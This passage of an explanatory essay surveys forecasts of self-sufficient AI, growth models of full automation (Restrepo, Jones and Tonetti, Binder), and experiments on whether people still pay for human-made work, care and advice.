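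A different set of forecasters gave a much earlier date for what sounds like a similar standard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The table sets these forecasts beside Cotra's and Lee's for self-sufficient AI:

| Forecasters | Standard | Even odds by |
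|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project's participants, 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Cotra, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | 2036 or earlier |
| Lee, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | About 2076 |

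Wording alone cannot explain the differences in this table. The expert panel gave a later date than the researchers did three years earlier, even though the panel's standard leaves out physical work. That standard does require higher quality, but the two surveys also asked different people.

Comparing one person's forecasts for different standards removes that problem. For 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance of nearly complete automation of AI research, 5% for AI that surpasses top human experts and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI, according to a summary of her Planned Obsolescence post. Someone who asked her only about "powerful AI" might have gotten any of these figures. She has also warned that changing the definition can double or triple the expected wait for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

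Cotra and Lee define self-sufficient AI the same way, but their forecasts for it differ by about forty years. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back mostly by their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks robots also lack good hands, durability and cheap repairs. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

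## Which work does economic growth depend on?

Economic growth depends on work that no other work can replace when it is scarce. If machines can do all of that work, an economy can keep growing without human labour, even if people still do other things. Economists disagree about how much work is like this and whether it includes looking after children.

### Two tasks and one number

Suppose an economy produces output *Y* from two tasks, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of each. Economists often combine them like this:

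*Y* = ((*x*₁^ρ + *x*₂^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ, which is never above 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on the other. When ρ is 1, the tasks are interchangeable and output is the average of the two amounts of work. When ρ is far below zero, output is close to the smaller amount, just as extra left shoes don't make more pairs without right shoes to match.

If both amounts start at 1, output is 1 whatever ρ is. Then machines take over the first task and raise *x*₁ to 100, while people do the same amount of the second as before. With ρ = −1, output is ((0.01 + 1)/2)^(−1), which is only 1.98. With ρ = 0.5, it is ((10 + 1)/2)², or 30.25. The table shows what happens if either amount then changes:

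| Task 1 (machines) | Task 2 (people) | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 | 32.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

With ρ = −1, output cannot exceed 2 unless people do more of the unautomated task, and production stops if they do none of it. With ρ = 0.5, losing this task reduces output by 17% when *x*₁ is 100 and only 2% when *x*₁ is 10,000, so its contribution becomes negligible as the machines improve.

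### Restrepo's model

Restrepo extends this reasoning to an economy with many kinds of work, all of which computers can do at some cost. The amount done of any one kind is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

Here *L* is the amount of work people do, *Q* is the compute (computing capacity) used for that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 50, then 100 units of compute replace two units of human work. For physical work, *Q* also includes the energy the machines use.

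The model assumes that every kind of work eventually has a finite α, which is how Restrepo defines AGI, and that total compute grows without limit. The first assumption makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the amount of that work also grows forever or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. Machines eventually do all of this work, because if only people did it, the amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the value of an extra unit would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to produce it.

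Supplementary work may stay with people, because an extra unit of it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute needed to automate it. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

A task can be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition even if a shortage of it would not stop growth. In the example with ρ = 0.5, output grows without limit even if people never do more of the second task. But the value of an extra unit of that task rises from 2.75 when *x*₁ is 100 to about 25 when *x*₁ is 10,000, and it keeps rising. The task is therefore a bottleneck, and machines will eventually do some of it. With ρ = 1, an extra unit always adds one half to output, so the task is supplementary.

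Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, people and compute no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker's wage equals the value of the compute that would replace them. But people who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than that, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

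Suppose there are ten workers, each replaceable by one unit of compute, and *A* is 1:

| Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| 90 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 990 | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |

Wages stay the same, but labour's share of income falls towards zero and almost all income goes to the owners of compute. In the last row, output would fall by 1% if all ten workers quit, which is why Restrepo says people would not be missed.

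Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Some of the workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, setting up the zone can't raise total output, so the workers must be worth at least as much outside it. But the argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for scarce land or energy.

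Individual workers can also lose. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a worker's wage drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with the worker's skill could do.

The results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Machines do all bottleneck work | Compute can replace people in every kind of work, and grows without limit |
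| Output grows as fast as compute | The same, and doubling all work doubles output |
| Wages approach the cost of replacement | Competitive markets pay people and compute what they add to output |
| Labour's share approaches zero | Compute grows without limit while the number of workers doesn't |
| Total wages don't fall | Compute and human skill are the only scarce resources |

The first assumption matters most. If even one essential task always needs a person, the economy could be stuck, as in the example with ρ = −1, no matter how much compute it has.

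Restrepo also considers using AGI for research. If compute grows at a rate *g*, output grows at *g*(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 2, compute growth of 20% a year gives output growth of 30%. Growth doesn't explode, but only because the model assumes that compute grows at a steady rate.

### Is looking after children a bottleneck?

Restrepo thinks hospitality, live performances and entertainment may be unnecessary for growth and expensive to reproduce with compute. He does not mention child care, but these are his closest examples. Reading to children at bedtime fits the same description, since factories could double their output while children heard the same number of stories. Other parts of child care may not fit it, because his list of possible bottlenecks includes feeding and sheltering people.

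The classification also depends on what parents would pay. If they would pay more and more for an hour with a human nanny as they got richer, the nanny's work would become a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. Machines would then take over that work if they could provide the same thing.

Restrepo assumes that, given enough compute, AI could do even work in which people value human contact. His example is an AI therapist that is as good as the best humans, knows the patient perfectly and is always available. He thinks these advantages could make up for any missing human touch. AI could plausibly do much of what a nanny does, but no amount of compute can make a machine the child's own parent. If people spent a constant share of their growing income on work that only humans could do, labour's share of income would not fall to zero.

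### Weak links

One brittle rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Economists call a task a weak link if it similarly limits the whole process, no matter how good everything else is.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones uses weak links to explain why computers haven't made people vastly richer. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises the essay, electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate.

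Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this idea into a model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their formula is like the one in the two-task example, but it covers many tasks and uses σ instead of ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Their main value for σ is 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.3. In the two-task example, that value of ρ would limit output to 1.35 when *x*₁ rises to 100.

They first ask what would happen if machines could do some of today's work in unlimited amounts. If that work now accounts for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

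(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP. For all the mental work that people do, Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP. The table shows how much GDP would rise:

| Work automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All mental work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(Their paper gives the 19% as 18%.) These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves all other work unchanged. Output would rise further if workers replaced by machines moved to the remaining tasks.

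In Jones and Tonetti's model of growth over time, machines take over more tasks each year, including research tasks, so automation produces ideas that speed up further automation. Growth depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the pace seen across private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

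In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result mainly shows that nothing in the model would then stop growth from accelerating. If some essential tasks do always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

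Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The kindergarten is a bottleneck in their model because σ is below 1, which makes every task essential. Output would fall to zero if any one of them were left undone. This assumption makes little sense for child care once machines have taken over the parents' jobs. The model doesn't include supplementary work, so it can't show that a shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold back an automated economy.

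The historical evidence for weak links is stronger than the evidence about any particular task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving but the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. However, they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". The loss also drops to 57% with σ = 0.1.

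Their forecasts are also sensitive to how soon automation happens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario of a newer version. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

### What if machines can do everything?

In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), Cunningham asks what standard economic models predict if machines can do every task a person can, including physical tasks through robots. He starts with 100 million AI workers in the United States, each equivalent to a person, and doubles their number every year. He then puts them into a common model in which labour receives two-thirds of income.

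If the effective workforce doubles and the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, output rises by 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)). Cunningham's draft gives an increase of one-third, too low for this formula. Extra output also pays for more machines and buildings, so before long output roughly doubles every year as well. Limits on land, energy or minerals would eventually slow this growth.

Cunningham replies to Jones and Tonetti that if there is a task only people can do, AGI has not arrived yet. He reads them as predicting modest growth because they expect AGI to be decades away. That is partly right, since their own model gives explosive growth once machines can do every task. In Restrepo's model, output would also double every year if compute did.

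Cunningham also does not think slow adoption would prevent rapid growth. Suppose businesses close only 3.5% of the gap each year between what they produce and what they could produce. After five years the economy could produce 32 times its original output, so closing even that much of the gap each year would more than double actual output.

These replies work only if the machines can do everything, and Cunningham doesn't try to show when they will. His starting figure of 100 million is also roughly the number of high-end AI chips he expects in 2030. A chip may replace an office worker, but it can't lay bricks without a robot, which people or machines would have to build.

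### What machines need in order to copy themselves

Restrepo and Cunningham both take the growth of compute as given, but it depends on work done in mines, power stations and chip factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could expand if machines did all of this work.

Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Combined with data on the equipment each industry uses, these tables show how quickly factories, machines and power stations could produce more of themselves. Today we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, since extra factories would have no workers. An automated economy could build its own workers, so it could reinvest far more of its output.

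Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods. His more detailed series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, first assumes that labour is free and factories run day and night, which gives a doubling time of 0.8 years. Including the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and fuel, and construction delays raises this to 1.2 years. If people also consume a substantial part of the output, the doubling time is about 2.2 years.

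The industries that matter most for this kind of growth are a small part of today's economy:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Binder concludes that how fast this economy can grow does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also removes workers' lunches, offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems from today's factory costs, because machines need none of them. With several less certain changes as well, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, the economy's doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

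The essential skills differ in how much they are likely to slow growth. Binder finds that poorer deposits of copper or iron make little difference because mining is only about 1% of output. Power is a bigger problem because cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown about fourfold. With 2030 costs for solar or nuclear power, the doubling time rises from about 0.9 years to 1.4 or 1.5. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

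Building takes time as well as skill, and growth would slow by more than a third if two years passed on average between paying for a structure and using it. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish factories in three to six months. Most now take one to two years.

Chip-making is harder to assess. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip-making might become the main obstacle, perhaps after a few doublings, because it is complex and expands slowly. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment, so the economy can afford to spend much more on them. But Lee fears that chip factories depend on know-how that nobody has written down, in which case more money may not be enough.

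Repair may be the weakest part of Binder's case. He assumes a $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour, so it earns back its price in six weeks. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. In a week, Binder's robot would earn only about $5,000. Binder also tests robots and computing that cost ten times as much, and output still doubles in about two years with today's working hours, but that test does not cover robots that last only weeks.

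Binder is more optimistic about hardware. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees do farm work and welding with simple two-fingered hooks. In his view, robots mainly lack a good enough mind to control them. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work, but not that they can do it cheaply for years without human repairs.

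To survive indefinitely, machines would also need to deal with rare or new problems. Planned Obsolescence mentions storms in the Earth's magnetic field, and heat and pollution from the machines' own industry. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems still depend on tens of millions of people, and suggests mapping every step of AI production to see how that number changes. Tracking that number would measure progress towards self-sufficiency more directly than a benchmark of office tasks.

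Growth might continue for a while even if some production still needed people. Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, everyone could move to the remaining task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, during which machines might learn the last task. This argument usefully corrects calculations that leave people in their old jobs, but it depends on people being able to switch, and a former accountant may take years to learn how to repair a chip-making machine.

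Another objection is that the economy may not follow the fastest path. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder for the research group Forethought commented online that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Conversable Economist adds that organisations and politics can be weak links too. Binder expects rules to slow the machines but not stop them, because any country that allowed them would become much richer than its neighbours.

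Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. One reply was that governments could use the output for an arms race, which has no natural limit. That would keep the factories growing without making anyone's life better. Binder's calculation would still count the extra missiles as growth, because it measures the quantity of goods and not their value to people. For the same reason, a bedtime story adds nothing to his total.

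## Would people still want other people to do some of the work?

People would probably still want other people to do some of the work, but this preference looks weaker in experiments than in surveys. Many people say they want human advice, art and comfort, then choose the machine's version once they have tried it or have to pay. Even a modest preference for human work could support many jobs if people spend more on each other's services as goods get cheaper. But those jobs wouldn't be evidence that production still needed people.

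### Three limits on automation

The economist Daniel Susskind thinks comparative advantage, preference and morality would each leave some paid work for people, even if machines were better at every useful task.

Comparative advantage means doing the work for which you give up the least other work. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football, where his work is much more valuable. Machines that were better at everything would likewise be most useful where their lead was largest, which would leave other tasks to people. Susskind is confident that some tasks would remain for this reason, but not that they would pay enough to live on, and in some of his models wages fall to zero.

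People may also prefer that a person does the work. A computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today a human partner probably adds nothing to a top chess program, but chess is still extremely popular because people like watching other people play. Susskind thinks this preference could weaken as tastes change. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if machines became much better at diagnosis, and audiences might even come to prefer music because a machine wrote it. He thinks the preference is more likely to last where people want someone to feel their suffering as well as understand it, as a dying person might.

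The moral limit covers work that people believe a human *ought* to do, such as sentencing a criminal. If they believe this because human judges explain their decisions better, their reason weakens as machines improve. Susskind thinks the limit would hold only for those who believe a human must decide regardless of the results, and he expects even them to find that belief harder to hold once machines are very capable.

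Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that the moral limit will last. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called reserving roles such as judge and juror for humans "transitional", because AI-run political systems would tend to outcompete the others once they were much more efficient. This forecast about which systems would survive gives no reason to think that keeping human judges would be a moral mistake.

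### How large a taste has to be

AI Impacts was considering a small group of diners who preferred human waiters when it argued that such waiters would make little difference. A preference for human work can support many jobs only if enough people share it and will pay enough for that work.

Suppose serving a meal costs $1 with a robot and $9 with a person, and it would take 100,000 human waiters to serve everyone. A diner gets a human waiter only if being served by a person is worth at least $8 more to them.

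| Diners who prefer a human waiter | What they would pay extra per meal | Human waiters with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $20 | 3,000 |
| 90% | $2 | 0 |
| 40% | $10 | 40,000 |

AI Impacts' example is like the first row. In the second row, nearly everyone prefers a human waiter, but not strongly enough to employ one. The second row can't be distinguished from the third by an experiment in which people only say which they prefer.

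Starbucks offers some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) describes how the company automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had encouraged customers to stay. A robot café could also have ceramic cups and better seats, so of these changes only the handwritten notes suggest that customers want human service.

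### What people pay for human-made art and games

People often like a work less when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants liked the same paintings less when they were labelled as AI-made, and rated them as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. The label lowered ratings even when participants said they could not tell human and AI works apart. In *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 72.9% of participants said they would pay more for creative work if a human had made it.

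Buyers behaved differently in an experiment with real money. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people improved simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI came up with the instructions. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play an improved game instead of the basic version for at least a minute.

Some buyers saw labels saying whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and others did not. Without labels, buyers would pay an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones. If buyers valued human design for its own sake, this gap should have shrunk a lot among those who saw labels, but it was still 6.0 cents. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. Buyers without labels could not guess who had designed a game, so the labels gave the others new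 information.

The AI's games also beat those of professionals in creative industries, by 0.16 standard deviations. This is the best evidence against a general willingness to pay for human work, but the test was narrow. The human designers were strangers to the buyers and had used AI themselves, and playing a cheap game for a minute offers little chance for human connection. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers who knew the designers might have behaved differently.

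An experiment with art prints gave a more favourable result for people. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, and Graelin Mandel asked participants to bid for prints and told them how many copies existed. Participants valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and an AI-made print 21% more. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, even if only one copy exists. A taste for rare objects may support some artists, but it could not support as many jobs as a preference for human nurses or teachers, because a work that everybody owned would no longer be exclusive.

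### Comfort and advice

In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) asked people whether they would rather get advice from a human or an AI on ten topics, using a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average answer was 63, a fairly large effect of 0.74 standard deviations. People most strongly preferred humans for advice on dating and relationships, and leaned slightly towards AI for advice on technology.

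Those answers were about hypothetical advice. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) gave participants the replies they chose. In three of its four studies, participants imagined events such as a father's death and repeatedly chose between a sympathetic reply from a person and one from an AI. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. Participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time.

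Yet they gave the AI's replies higher ratings for empathy and for making them feel heard. For events in their own lives, the difference was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When the human replies came from crisis workers and other writers chosen for their skill, the AI's lead shrank and people chose the human more often.

Wenger and colleagues made the human reply free, so their results cannot show how many people would pay for one. The replies also came from strangers. Someone who gets a message from a friend knows that the friend cares, and these studies did not test the effect of knowing that.

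Labels also affect how comforting people find a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. The advantage disappeared when both kinds of reply were accurately labeled. An AI may therefore need to write better replies than a person to make people feel equally heard.

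People also say they would pay little for emotional support from AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people said how much they would pay each month for AI agents that help with different parts of life. The median was $8.99 for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support, the lowest of any category. But many people can already talk to a chatbot for free, and we can't tell from these answers what they would pay a person.

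### Does the preference fade with use?

Seeing what a machine can do makes people more willing to use it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* column and compared the columnist's advice with GPT-4's. Each of the 642 participants saw the dilemmas in one of three ways:

| What participants saw | Chose AI |
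|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with labels | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without labels | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% probably overstates how much their minds changed, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The last two rows are a fair comparison because both groups read the same advice and answered the same question. Knowing who wrote the advice lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points.

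In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

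That looks like a strong pull towards machines, but most participants had wanted the AI to begin with. The numbers of people in each group show how much changed:

| Partner in the conversation | Wanted AI before | Wanted AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and then wanted human company more. They had expected to be judged but found the stranger less judgmental than they had feared. A short conversation can therefore increase people's desire for human company as well as reduce it. The AI got better ratings than the human partners mainly from people who had asked for an AI.

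Longer use moved people towards machines. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those who had personal conversations every day, the preference for discussing personal matters with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). Shi and colleagues report that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. A month is too short to show whether the change would continue. All these studies also compare machines with human adults as companions for other adults. Young children, who talked less about a story with a smart speaker than with an adult, may respond differently.

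Imas gives an evolutionary reason why the preference might last. People who want human company may be more likely to find partners and have children, so natural selection could preserve it. But selection takes many generations, and Shi and colleagues found changes within a month.

### If people are still the customers

These results are relevant to the strongest objection to treating care and company as unimportant, which is that if people remain the customers, looking after them is part of what an economy is for. Leaving bedtime stories out of the standard because factories can run without them seems to confuse the means with the end.

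Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where part of what people pay for is that a human did the work. Spending moved away from farming in the same way once food was cheap. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors.

Suppose a family spends $80 a week on goods and $20 on services from other people. Machines then cut the price of goods by 90%. Even if the family buys twice as many goods, it spends only $16 on them. If it spends the remaining $84 on human services, their share of its spending rises from 20% to 84%, even though the family likes human company no more than it did before.

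Trammell replies that people could spend the money on new products instead. An economist in Mongolia in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend the rest of their income on singers. But people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Rich people today spend more on human services than poor people do, but they choose from today's products, so their habits are a poor guide to what people will buy when machines have invented many more.

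This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the habits of the rich, but singers are an unusually unfavourable example for human labour because a recording lets one singer serve millions, which a nurse can't do. Imas includes nurses, teachers, child-care workers and hospitality staff in the relational sector, and says such work already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States.

Another problem, according to Patel, is that people would spend some of their money on each other and some on goods from machines, but machines would not hire human baristas. Money would therefore leave the human economy without coming back as wages, and that economy could become a shrinking part of the whole. Imas accepts that labour's share of income might fall, and says nobody has collected the data needed to predict how far. Collecting it would take experiments that measure how much less people pay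 for a service when a machine does each part of it.

Even if Imas is right, the objection concerns welfare and employment, not whether machines have taken over production. Machines could run every farm, power station and chip factory while half of all adults worked as nannies, nurses and waiters. If those adults stopped work, children and patients would suffer and GDP would fall, but the power stations would keep running and the factories would keep expanding. Machines would therefore be able to sustain production without people, though judging whether people are well cared for would require a different measure.

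The number of jobs can also understate how much work machines do. Imas describes a doctor whose paperwork and diagnoses are all automated but who still gives patients the news and supports them. If patients will pay more for that, the job survives, and employment statistics would still show one doctor even though machines do nearly all the tasks.

### Do jobs vanish at a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning it may be as transformative as electricity but will take decades to change the economy. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing their steam engines with electric generators. Reorganising factories around the assembly line took about 40 years, and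 Narayanan expects offices to need a similar overhaul.

Narayanan points to jobs that were predicted to disappear but didn't. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, even though machine translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago. In software, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. People still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. He compares the change to moving from rowing a boat to steering a ship.

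In each of these cases, machines did part of a job and people did the rest, so cheaper output could create more work for people. The pattern might not hold if machines could do the whole job. Narayanan allows for this, saying the framework applies unless some future discontinuity makes AI's effects unlike those of the past.

His view is also partly about what people should permit. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be disastrous for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI did exactly what people wanted, and he calls for policies to prevent it. To that extent, he defends a moral limit like Susskind's. If he is right about the pace, machines could meet the definition of HLMI, which ignores adoption, decades before most jobs changed beyond recognition.

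### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Having a job is not the same as earning a living from it. Matthew Barnett, in an article for Epoch AI, argued that AGI could push human wages below the cost of staying alive. The argument uses a standard formula for wages:

wage = (1 − *a*) × *A* × (*K*/*L*)^*a*

*L* is the amount of labour, *K* is the amount of capital (such as machines and buildings), *A* is the level of technology and *a* is capital's share of income, often about one-third. If AI workers multiply *L* by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to a tenth of what it was, because 1,000^(1/3) is 10. Better technology could offset this, but *A* would have to rise tenfold. Barnett replies that technological progress must stop eventually.

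Critics reply that AI is capital, like the power loom. If *K* rises 1,000-fold instead of *L*, the same formula makes wages ten times higher. Which version applies depends on whether the machines need people to work with them. Looms needed operators, so they made workers more productive. Machines that can do every task without help are closer to extra workers, which favours Barnett's version. But the extra workers would also produce more capital, so holding *K* fixed exaggerates the fall in wages.

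Comparative advantage does not keep wages up. Suppose a machine costs 50 cents an hour to run and can give ten haircuts an hour. Each haircut then costs 5 cents, so a barber who takes an hour over each one can earn at most 5 cents an hour from customers who don't care whether a person or a machine cuts their hair. The barber can earn a living only from customers who will pay extra for a human, so the preference limit matters more for wages.

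The critics also expect the change to be gradual. They think call-centre staff will be replaced soon, while doctors will keep their jobs longer because they need licences, their mistakes can do serious harm and patients want human contact. People might also respond by working shorter hours or retiring earlier.

Restrepo's more reassuring result on wages assumes that land is not scarce, but a commenter in the debate about Barnett's article thought land would be the deciding factor. The commenter argued that if the land that feeds a worker could instead hold computers that do the same job many times over, the worker could not afford the rent. Another commenter replied that computers can go where people can't live or farm, and that it would take an enormous number of data centres to make land scarce.

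Barnett is optimistic that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare payments and charity even if wages were very low, since an economy with so many machines would be extremely rich. Imas, like Brynjolfsson, worries that people would have little power to protect such payments. Giving everyone shares in companies would offer more protection, but someone would have to choose the companies before knowing which would succeed.
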